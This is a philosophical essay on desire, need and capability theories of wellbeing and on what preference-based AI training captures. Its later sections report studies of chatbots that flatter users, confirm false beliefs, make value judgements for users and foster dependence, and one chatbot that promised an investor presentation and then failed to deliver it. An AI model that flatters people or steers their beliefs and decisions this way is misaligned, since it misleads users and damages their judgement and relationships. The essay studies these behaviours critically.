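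The results are uneven across the two platforms. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 to have everyone leave, but the median Instagram user would have needed to be paid $10, so by this measure most Instagram users in the sample didn't feel trapped. The order reversed when users were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, with 33% saying yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. The two answers needn't match, because four weeks without an app on one campus is different from a world without it. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the exact dollar amounts. On both platforms, the gap between what people require to leave alone and what they would accept for everyone to leave is large enough that it would remain even if the amounts were considerably off.

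### What a desire theorist can say

None of this is evidence against the desire theory. A critic who says that prices neglect the poor woman's strong desire assumes that satisfying it would be good for her, as desire theorists believe.

The same is true of the students on TikTok. Many of them want most of all for nobody on campus to use it, and they aren't getting that. Their screen time and the $55 don't show this, because no student can choose for the whole campus. The desire theory allows us to consider options people don't have. The researchers discovered the trap by asking about such an option, which they also measured in money. So their experiment counts against treating the price of one choice as the value of a whole product, but it leaves open whether carefully chosen trade-offs can show what people prefer.

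Some of the $24 may reflect wishes about other people, such as a student's hope that her friends will spend less time on their phones. The researchers tried to limit this by saying the others would receive just enough money to compensate them for leaving. If some of the $24 still reflects such wishes, a desire theorist has to decide whether a wish about somebody else's habits can affect the student's own wellbeing, as with Parfit's wish for the stranger to be cured.

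The problem of comparing people is harder for a desire theorist to set aside. To say that the medicine does more good than the fridge, she has to claim that one person's desire can be stronger than another's. People's choices show how each of them ranks their own options, but not whose desire is stronger. Heathwood's idea of genuine attraction may help, because we often seem able to tell that one person is desperate for something and another only mildly keen. But it doesn't give us a number for the strength of each person's desire, and an economist who stops adding up dollars will need some other quantity to add.

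## What is a need, and how does it differ from a want?

An economist might add up needs instead of dollars. Most people would say that the woman who bids $488 needs her medicine, that the man who bids $998 only wants his second wine fridge, and that this difference matters more than the size of their bids. Harry Frankfurt's *Necessity and Desire* (1984) notes that we tend to treat claims about needs as more urgent than claims about wants. But to replace preferences with needs, we have to know what a need is and how to find out who has one.

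### Needs are not states of mind

People needed vitamin D long before anyone had heard of it in the twentieth century, because children who don't get enough can develop rickets. McLeod (2011) points out in *Knowledge of Need* that trees have needs too, and trees have no minds.

Wants, unlike needs, depend on how a person thinks of the thing wanted. Vitamin C and ascorbic acid are the same substance, so a man with scurvy needs it whichever name is used. But he may want vitamin C and refuse ascorbic acid because the second name sounds to him like a cleaning chemical.

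McLeod also argues that nobody can feel a need. Suppose Al is taking a medicine that makes him thirsty. He feels exactly as he would if he needed a drink, but he doesn't need one. Someone with a stomach injury may be dehydrated and badly want to drink, but need to avoid drinking because it would hurt him. Thirst is therefore only evidence of a need, much as pain can be evidence of a disease.

Needs and wants overlap, since people often want what they need. Some things are good for us even though we neither want nor need them. *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* (Fardell, 2022) gives the example of an improving but unexciting book.

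### Needing something for a purpose

Many needs have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, such as an arsonist's need for a match to start a fire. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls these "goal needs" and contrasts them with "welfare needs", which are needs for things that help give a person a certain minimum quality of life. The arsonist would no longer need a match if he gave up arson, but he will need water whatever he decides to do.

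In 1965 the philosopher Brian Barry argued that needs have no special importance. On his view, "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so the only interesting question is whether Y is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives one example that fits this view and one that doesn't. We can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, and learn that she burns easily, but it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. The philosopher David Wiggins concludes that "need" has a second sense, in which avoiding harm is already part of the word's meaning.

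Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, offers a simpler explanation: "need" works like "must". Both words have one meaning, and the context tells us which standard is relevant. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates" is about the rules for winning a nomination. "Hillary needs water" is usually about her health, but it could mean that the law requires citizens to carry water, or that it is time to water Hillary's prize plants.

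Fletcher is probably right about the word "need", but this doesn't make needs unimportant. Avoiding harm matters to people in a way that winning a nomination may not, and they still need to avoid harm if they change their plans. But Barry's point shows that we can't explain why needs matter without saying what harm is.

### Wiggins's definition

Suppose a woman's kidneys have failed, and on Monday her doctor says she needs dialysis by Friday. On Wiggins's definition, as Colton restates it, the doctor is right if there is at least one realistic future from Monday onwards in which she is unharmed next week, and in every such future she has dialysis by Friday.

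- **From Monday onwards.** We hold fixed the laws of nature and everything that has already happened. Her kidneys have failed, so futures in which they never did are irrelevant. The date also lets needs come and go, since she didn't need dialysis last year.
- **Realistic.** We ignore futures that the technology, economy or politics of the time couldn't bring about, such as one in which a laboratory grows her a new kidney by Thursday. Wiggins also excludes futures that involve morally unacceptable acts. She still needs dialysis even if a gang could get her a kidney by kidnapping somebody.
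- **Unharmed.** We judge harm by a standard of flourishing that depends on the context. Wiggins never says precisely what harm is.
- **At least one such future.** Without this clause, a patient who was certain to be harmed whatever happened would need everything, including a trombone. There would be no unharmed future in which she lacked one.

The definition doesn't include what the woman wants. She still needs dialysis if she is terrified of needles and refuses treatment. Even if she longs for a week in Spain, she doesn't need one, because in some realistic futures she stays at home and comes to no harm.

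Wiggins then distinguishes needs by how grave the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, how far the need could change, and whether something else could substitute. On his view, the needs that matter morally are those where the harm is grave, the need is hard to change, and there is hardly any substitute. A patient's need for dialysis meets these conditions, but their need for a car to reach the clinic may not if there is a bus.

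### Where the definition goes wrong

Colton imagines waking up in a desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. Warm clothes, a large campfire or a dune buggy would each save you, and you would naturally say that you need each of them. But no single item is present in every future in which you survive unharmed, so Wiggins's definition implies that you need only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". Similarly, if a transplant by Friday were realistic, the kidney patient would need either dialysis or a transplant, rather than dialysis specifically.

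The definition also counts some things as needs that aren't. Under it, a person needs something if there is *some* later time at which she would be unharmed only if she had it. A woman with a painful dental appointment tomorrow will be unharmed that day only if she skips it, so the definition implies that she needs to skip it, even if this will cause weeks of toothache. It also implies that she needs whatever is true in every future, since that is true in every future in which she is unharmed. For example, she needs each animal born a thousand years from now to be identical to itself, which doesn't seem to do her any good.

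Colton's alternative compares what would happen if she got the thing with what would happen if she didn't. She needs it if both of these are true:

1. For some stretch of time, her life would be less unsatisfactory with it than without it.
2. Her life from now on would be better on the whole with it.

A life is unsatisfactory when it falls below a threshold. Colton suggests setting the threshold at what we would ordinarily call a good life, which is higher than a minimally decent one.

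Suppose we score each day from 0 to 10 and set the threshold for a satisfactory day at 5. If the woman goes to the dentist, she has a day at 3 and then ten days at 7, a total of 73. If she skips the appointment, she has a day at 7 and then ten days of toothache at 2, a total of 27. She needs to go, because going improves ten unsatisfactory days and raises the total. She doesn't need to skip it, because that would improve one bad day but lower the total. A massage that would raise a day from 8 to 9 is good for her, but she doesn't need it, because the day was already satisfactory. She needs the warm clothes in the desert because she would freeze without them.

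People also need protection against harms that may never happen. Colton accounts for this by using expected values, which average the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a bomb will kill anyone who goes near it today. If death scores 0 and survival scores 7, approaching the bomb has an expected value of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, while staying away has a value of 7. Everyone therefore needs to stay away.

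This works less well for small risks. If driving without a seat belt has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone whose days score 7, the expected value of her day is still 6.99993, well above the threshold. Colton's account then seems to imply that she doesn't need a seat belt, although it is meant to cover such precautions. We could repair it by averaging how far each possible outcome falls below the threshold. Without a belt, the average shortfall is 5 ÷ 100,000, and wearing one reduces it.

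Philosophers also disagree about where to put the threshold. In Fletcher's example, Felipe is flourishing when he catches an illness that will leave him in moderate pain for long periods and less able to pursue his projects. He will survive and still be able to run his own life. Felipe seems right to say he needs a transplant, so a threshold of mere survival or minimal functioning is too low.

Fletcher finds it more plausible to drop the fixed threshold and say that we need whatever we must have to avoid harm, where harm means becoming worse off than we are now. This handles Felipe's case, but it is unfair to people who have always been badly off. If a woman has been undernourished all her life, another year of small meals may leave her no worse off. On this view she wouldn't then need more food, so a fixed threshold like Colton's seems better.

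### Needs that come from desires

Some needs depend on what a person wants. A man who wants to build a model railway needs track. Frankfurt thinks a need like this has no special moral weight, because the man could choose not to want a railway, which makes the need "his own concoction". Other needs, such as a sick man's need for medicine, don't depend on any desire.

Frankfurt also describes a case in between, in which a need depends on a desire that the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction. An addict will suffer without the drug, and he can't prevent this by changing his mind. Frankfurt therefore gives the addict's need the kind of moral weight he gives the sick man's need, but not the model-builder's.

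Addiction is an awkward example, because a dose that spares the addict a terrible night may prolong his addiction for years. If it does, then on Colton's account he needs treatment rather than the dose, because the dose makes his life worse on the whole.

Fardell has better examples. One woman paints because she enjoys it, and could take up gardening instead without losing anything. Another can't give up painting at will, and nothing else would do as well. Fardell calls the second woman's painting a commitment and argues that she really needs to paint, although most people don't. A person can have a commitment without realising it, or wrongly believe that she has one.

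This seems true to many people's experience, but such needs would be very hard to measure. The main evidence is the painter's feeling that she *must* paint, which Fardell admits is fallible, and a desire theorist could say that she simply has a strong, lasting desire. Fardell doesn't propose commitments as a standard for what others owe the painter, and such a standard would be unfair to people whose commitments cost less to fulfil.

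### Measuring what people lack

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because lacking either impairs a person's ability to take part in any way of life. By autonomy they mean the mental ability to weigh options and decide between them. To make these basic needs measurable, they list "intermediate" needs that social science links to health and autonomy, including nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, education and safe childbearing.

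Each of these needs has its own indicators. For food and water, researchers can count the people who get too few calories or have no safe water supply, and for housing, those who are homeless or live in overcrowded homes. Life expectancy and child mortality show how well a society meets the need for health, while illiteracy and severe mental illness are signs that people lack autonomy.

The capability approach, which Sen developed, instead measures people's real opportunities. A woman who fasts for her religion and a woman who has no food may be equally hungry, but only the first could eat if she chose to. She has the capability to be well nourished and the other woman doesn't. The best-known index to come out of this approach, the United Nations' Human Development Index, combines health, education and income. It gives a country a score from 0 to 1 on each, based on life expectancy, years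 of schooling and national income per person, and takes the geometric mean:

index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country that scores 0.80 for health, 0.60 for education and 0.70 for income has an index of about 0.70. The calculation doesn't include what people want, so a country can't raise its score by persuading girls that they don't care about school.

But the index measures capabilities only roughly. Life expectancy shows how long people live, and income is a means to opportunities, so neither distinguishes the woman who fasts from the one who has no food. A national average can also rise while a village school still refuses girls.

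Doyal and Gough allow for differences between societies by distinguishing needs from their satisfiers, the particular things that meet them. Everyone needs protection from dangers to health, but this takes different forms in the Arctic and in a region with malaria. David Miller, a political philosopher, argues that some needs themselves vary, because people need whatever a minimally decent life requires in their own society. Food is therefore a need everywhere, while literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. In the capability approach, the opportunity can stay the same across societies while the resources it requires differ. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, in whose day an English labourer had to have a linen shirt to appear in public without shame.

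Measuring shortfalls helps us compare people, a problem that willingness to pay left unsolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two people, one 1,000 kilocalories a day short of what she needs and the other 500 short. We can say who lacks more without knowing what either would pay. Suppose there are only 600 kilocalories to share between them. Dividing the food in proportion to their shortfalls gives them 400 and 200, which leaves them 600 and 300 short. To leave each of them 450 short, we would give them 550 and 50.

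We can't determine from the measurements which division is fair, or how many missing calories are as bad as a missing year of school. The Human Development Index, for example, has to weight health, education and income, and its designers chose to weight them equally.

### What counts as harm?

Colton's account refers to how well a person's life is going but leaves open what makes it go well, so a desire theorist can adopt it. For the woman whose village school refused girls, suppose wellbeing at twelve was −5 without school and would have been +13 with it. If we put the threshold at 0, she needed to go. By forty she has stopped wanting an education. Her wellbeing is +4 at home and would fall to −4 if she were sent to college. According to the theory, she no longer needs an education because she no longer wants one.

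Even if people's needs depend on their desires, they can need things they don't want. A child who loves to run needs vitamin D, although she has never heard of it, because rickets would frustrate desires she does have. But when people's desires adapt to deprivation, their needs will adapt too on this view, so appealing to needs instead of desires doesn't avoid the problem.

The alternative is to say that harm doesn't depend on desire. We can then say that being unable to read harms the woman at forty whether or not she minds. Critics of desire theories want this answer, but they reach it by assuming that an education is good for people who don't want one. That is an objective theory of wellbeing, and they still have to defend it. Saying that she *needs* an education gives a desire theorist no new reason to agree. Treating harm as suffering, as a hedonist would, doesn't help either, because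 she is contented.

Fletcher similarly concludes that if people need whatever they must have to avoid harm, then harm explains why needs matter, and need is not a fundamental idea in ethics. We can't avoid this conclusion by defining needs as whatever morality requires us to provide, because people can need things that nobody has a duty to give them. If a hiker lies unconscious and badly dehydrated where nobody can reach him, he needs water, but nobody has a duty to give it to him because nobody can.

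Doyal and Gough's theory suggests a way to identify needs without deciding which ways of life are good. If people need health and autonomy for any way of life, they need them whatever they want. This argument works well for health. Malaria interferes with nearly everything a person might want to do, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective theorists can all agree that people need protection from it.

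This argument works less well further down the list. The woman who wants only a quiet home can have one without being able to read. To show that she needs an education, Doyal and Gough have to say that a life without one is impaired, or that she should be able to live in ways she doesn't want to. They would have to defend either claim without relying on what she wants.

The philosopher David Braybrooke's account has the same difficulty. He counts something as a basic need if people can't carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it, and his list includes companionship and sexual activity. A contented nun seems to be a counterexample. Braybrooke can reply that people need a genuine choice about whether to take on these roles, but the nun may be glad to have given up that choice.

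So the dilemma is only a minor problem for using needs to measure the most serious deprivations, because the rival theories of wellbeing agree about those. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to replace a theory of wellbeing with a theory of needs.

### Do needs grow as societies get richer?

People once considered refrigerators, central heating and internet access luxuries, but many now call them needs. A sceptic may suspect that a need is only a desire that society expects everyone to be able to satisfy. If so, the number of needs will keep growing as long as production grows.

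We can often tell whether someone needs a thing by asking whether he would be worse off without it even if he didn't want it. Where employers advertise jobs only online, a man who hates computers will struggle to find work without the internet, so he needs it. If he doesn't care about eccentric loafers, he loses nothing by not having any, so he doesn't need them. His grandfather didn't need the internet, because employers advertised jobs in the newspaper. A society can thus create real needs as well as new wants, and a country that gets richer doesn't automatically have fewer unmet needs.

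Medicine raises a different worry, because each new treatment gives somebody a new need and no health service can meet them all. The usual reply is that a need doesn't have to override every other consideration. Its weight can depend on the resources available and on the burden that meeting it would place on others. This is sensible, but it means that showing a patient needs a treatment doesn't settle whether to pay for it.

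### Who decides what people need?

Anyone who tells other people what they need faces the question of who has the authority to decide, which Marcuse couldn't answer about false needs. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between extending their library and buying exercise equipment. They need exercise for their health and merely want the extension, but they would much rather have the extension. It would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment.

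Defenders of needs can agree. Frankfurt thinks it often makes sense for a person to sacrifice something she needs, even very badly, for something she only desires. Whether somebody needs a thing is also a separate question from whether anyone may impose it on her. The kidney patient's doctor can be correct that she needs dialysis without having the right to force it on her.

Capability theorists claim an advantage here because they aim to give people opportunities and let them choose. But a policy based on needs can also do this, by offering exercise equipment to anyone who wants it. Sometimes more choice also has no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that when a village gets clean water, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give people a choice.

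Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, recommends giving people a say in what counts as a need. This is a better safeguard against experts who impose their own values. But people who have adapted to deprivation may leave out things they need, and the organisers must then either accept the omissions or overrule the people they consulted.

### What needs leave out

A theory of needs is of little use to people who already have enough. For example, it can't help a woman choose between two careers that would both give her a good life. Sen also worried that focusing on minimum requirements would weaken opposition to inequality, since it gives no guidance about how to share what remains once everyone has reached the minimum.

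Colton raises the threshold for needs and Fardell counts commitments, so both treat more things as needs. The more they include, the more people will disagree about what belongs on the list. The capability approach covers more of life, but it also counts trivial opportunities, such as the option to buy a fancy sports car. When Sen and Nussbaum narrow it to basic or central capabilities, they have to work out what people can't do without, as a theorist of needs does.

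### Finding out by asking

Needs may seem to have a practical advantage over desires, because we can discover them without relying on what people tell us. No survey could have revealed that people need vitamin D. McLeod compares this kind of knowledge to a gardener's knowledge that roses need water. The gardener has seen what happens to roses without water, and concludes that they can't flourish without it.

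Doctors usually begin by asking patients where it hurts, and McLeod accepts that people normally know their everyday needs, such as whether they need a drink, better than their listeners do. Needs differ from desires in that a patient's report is only evidence of her need, and other evidence, such as a medical examination, can outweigh it.

Examinations are much less useful for the other items on Doyal and Gough's list. A blood test can show that a recluse lacks vitamin D, but no test shows whether she has too few friends. Researchers can find out how often she sees anyone and observe that most people who live like her become unhappy or ill. But to learn whether she is an exception, they have to ask her how she is, and if she has adapted to being alone, she may well say that she is fine.

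## What does an AI system learn from people's stated preferences?

Companies that build AI systems collect people's preferences on a very large scale by asking which of two answers is better, or whether a conversation deserves a thumbs up. They use the replies to change how their systems behave. This is the usual form of preference-based alignment, which means designing an AI system to satisfy the preferences of one or more people. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, this seems like a good way to make AI systems benefit their users, but whether it works depends on what the replies record.

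### From Russell's proposal to a score

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known case for preference-based alignment in *Human Compatible* (2019). He worried about machines that pursue a fixed, badly specified goal. For example, a household robot whose only goal is a tidy living room might throw away a child's drawings. Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. A robot that is uncertain whether the family wants the drawings has a reason to ask before throwing them away.

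By preferences, Russell meant everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Developers usually collect something much narrower. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a score. It turns scores into predictions with this formula, where e is about 2.718:

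chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.368) ≈ 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose it scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1.5, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred, and then a rater picks B. The adjustment slightly lowers A's score and raises B's. If 73 out of 100 raters preferred A, the best-fitting difference between the scores would be about 1. The model also learns features that preferred answers tend to share, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

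*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption about human choice behind this formula, which is that the chance of someone choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × the option's value to her). The number β measures how reliably she chooses the option she values most. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always chooses that option. With two options and β set to 1, we get the formula above.

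Under this assumption, raters' mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out when there are enough ratings. But if raters make a systematic mistake, such as taking a confident tone for a sign of accuracy, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores however many ratings developers collect.

Developers now use written principles as well. In one method, a chatbot criticises its own answers against a list of principles and rewrites them, and developers then train it on the new versions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that training often includes artificial examples generated from written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, but that human feedback still plays a central role. The principles can correct some of the raters' mistakes, but somebody has to decide what they should be.

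### What the score leaves out

Applying the simple desire theory requires knowing how strongly a person wants something. A reward model's scores depend instead on how consistently people choose one answer over another, which can be very different from how strongly they want it.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, and 99 out of 100 raters choose the one without it. The best-fitting difference in score is about 4.6. Now suppose a man asks about chest pain, and one answer tells him to see a doctor today while the other tells him to wait a week. The raters, who have no medical training, favour the first answer 60 to 40. The difference in score is only about 0.4, although the man cares far more about surviving than about a spelling mistake.

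Developers could ask raters how much better one answer is than another. That would help with the spelling mistake, but raters who can't tell which medical advice is right also can't judge how much the difference matters.

The scores also have no meaningful zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore shows that an answer ranks above others, not that it benefited anyone. The scores can't distinguish satisfying a desire from merely frustrating it less, a difference that matters on the simple theory.

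Developers pool comparisons from many raters, which causes another problem. Tan and colleagues report that this pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Suppose two raters slightly prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z, while a third finds X deeply insulting and ranks the answers in the opposite order. X gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, Y gets 3 and Z gets 2. X wins despite the insult because the Borda count doesn't measure how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another.

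Learning from raters' comparisons still improves on willingness to pay in one respect. A rich rater's comparison counts for no more than a poor rater's, so a second wine fridge wouldn't outrank medicine just because its buyer has more money. But this equal weighting also means that a comparison from someone who hardly cares counts as much as one from someone who cares a lot.

### Whose preferences are they?

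People who rate AI answers often aren't trying to choose what they want for themselves. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move home to look after her mother. A company pays a rater to compare two answers using written guidelines, and he picks the one that is clearer and considers more of her options. His choice may be excellent evidence of which answer is clearer, but it is almost no evidence of what he wants for his own life and no direct evidence of what she wants for hers.

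Tan and colleagues call a judgement of how well something meets the standards for its kind a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. A person who hates poetry can still judge which of two sonnets better follows the instructions for writing a sonnet. They contrast such judgements with welfare preferences, which concern what is good for oneself, and with preferences that take everything into account, including morality. For example, users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from a living author, but still think on reflection that it shouldn't write them.

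Researchers at OpenAI who used this method to train a language model in 2022 acknowledged that they had aligned it with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

The rater's choice therefore avoids some of the objections to using desires to measure wellbeing. If he grew up poor and has learned to want very little, he can still tell which answer is clearer. But he can do this because the comparison isn't about how his life is going, so we can't treat it as a measure of his wellbeing. To infer anything about the woman's wellbeing from his choice, we have to assume that the guidelines describe what helps people like her, that he applies them correctly, and that she isn't unusual.

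A thumbs up from the woman herself would be closer to what a desire theorist needs, but she would still be rating an answer before she had moved house or decided not to.

### Four assumptions about preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that most work on alignment is "preferentist", by which they mean that it relies on two or more of these theses:

1. People act, at least approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
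2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, meaning expected value on that scale, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They object to the first thesis partly because people can't always rank their options. A student may be unable to say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a musician. If she valued the two careers exactly equally, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should make her choose law, but it probably won't. A single scale can't represent her preferences, because it would have to rank one career above the other or rank them equal.

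Their objection to the third thesis is that preferences vary with the situation, change over time and often concern other people. When a person's preferences conflict, the instruction to satisfy them doesn't determine which ones to satisfy.

The usual argument for the fourth thesis is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

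U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but equal weights mean nothing until we can put different people's utilities on the same scale. We had the same difficulty comparing the medicine and the fridge.

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still be a desire theorist, because none of the four theses is a claim about what wellbeing is. A desire theorist can agree that people often choose badly and that some of their desires aren't comparable. She can also deny that an AI system should always satisfy its user, since the user may want to hurt somebody. A hedonist could accept the third thesis because he thinks people usually know what they will enjoy.

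Tan and colleagues also think developers misdescribe their own methods. Raters judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so their choices are data about those standards, and training on them aligns a system with the standards rather than with anyone's preferences. This seems right for hired raters who are given guidelines, but it fits a user's thumbs up less well, because nobody tells the user what to judge.

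In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed how alignment research treats human values. They started from four influential papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% treated values as principles.

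These numbers probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. The sample also ends in 2024. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated values as fixed is weak evidence. They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, which makes the 82% figure more reliable.

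### Do people prefer flattery?

If users' ratings measured how much an answer benefited them, helpful criticism would tend to score well. Researchers have tested this by studying sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give people undeserved agreement or flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which took some people's side and disapproved of what the others had done. Those who got support became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people still rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering chatbot more.

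Even if the desire theory is true, people can give better ratings to answers that are much worse for them by the standard of their own desires. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister. He wants reassurance with a strength of 3 and wants to be on good terms with her again with a strength of 10. A flattering answer reassures him, so he doesn't apologise and they stay estranged, which gives 3 − 10 = −7. A critical answer doesn't reassure him but leads him to apologise, and she forgives him, which gives 10 − 3 = +7. He rates the answer straight after reading it, when only his desire for reassurance has been satisfied or frustrated, so the flattering answer gets the better rating.

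The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so they don't show whether people were drawn to the flattery or put off by the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with one. In it, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and said which they would most like to go on talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

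People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that many of them wanted something other than good advice, rather than mistaking flattery for it. A desire theorist has no objection to wanting to feel understood. But most people also want to *be* understood, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone can produce the feeling without the understanding. According to the theory, their desire to be understood is then unsatisfied, just as someone's desire for her letter to arrive is unsatisfied if she wrongly believes that it did. A rating doesn't show whether a user was understood or only felt understood.

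People like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived quality peaked at neutral or mildly supportive answers and fell for more flattering ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two flattering versions and an "objective" one. The ordinary version had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one got 3.76 and 3.73.

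The neutral chatbot in the three-way choice may also have been unusually cold, because the researchers used a second step to remove any supportive language. So the safest conclusion is that people favour warmth and some agreement. Training a chatbot on their ratings would tend to discourage bluntness, including in cases like the man's quarrel with his sister, but it wouldn't necessarily make the chatbot praise everything.

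### Ratings in real conversations

Experiments of this kind last minutes or weeks and use chatbots that researchers have set up to flatter. Sharma and colleagues instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could undermine a user's judgement. This can happen in three ways. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as a user's conviction that his colleagues are spying on him. It might make a value judgement for someone, for example by telling her that her partner is toxic and she must leave. Or it might take over an action that should express a user's own values, such as writing a message to her ex-husband that she sends word for word.

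To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those that were plainly irrelevant, such as technical requests, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
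| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The grades are approximate. Over 95% of those checked against human judgements were within one level, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. For example, a grader that called everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe.

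In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements. In the main set of 1.5 million conversations, some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

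The researchers looked for expressions of regret to identify many of the cases in which people had acted on the advice, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people like bad advice until they try it. The researchers may also have missed people who sent Claude's message and were pleased but never mentioned it, or who regretted it and never came back. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

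One exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, who still rated their conversations above average. For example, a man who wrongly comes to believe that his neighbours are watching him might thank Claude for helping him see it. He presumably wants to know the truth and to be safe, and he thinks he has achieved both. But his desire to know the truth is unsatisfied, whatever he feels, and he may lose friends he wants to keep. On the desire theory, the conversation was therefore bad for him, even if he rated it highly.

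Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this preference carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt disempowering replies from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew. So the reward model didn't share the users' apparent preference for such replies, perhaps because its training reflected standards as well as approval, but it didn't select against them either.

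### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the high ratings, "a robust human desire to defer". People ask Claude what to do and usually accept the answer without being pushed. Letting someone else decide can be sensible, as when a patient follows her doctor's advice.

If that is what users want, a desire theorist has no reason to discount it. Suppose a woman spends all day making decisions at work and is delighted to let a chatbot plan her meals. She gets what she wants and still wants it a month later, so she is better off. Someone who thinks she would be better off planning her own meals, even though she doesn't want to, is relying on an objective theory. The case is different if she also wants to run her own life and notices too late that she has stopped.

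*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. Participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had made them more able to run their lives. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support for autistic children, but after using a chatbot he felt able to judge how good his son's clinicians were. An American business owner said a chatbot had told her it would make a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

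The people whose lives were least stable tended to report the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, described her chatbot as her adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. An automatic grader might well flag her conversations because she was handing major decisions to the chatbot, but by her own account they helped her get things she badly wanted.

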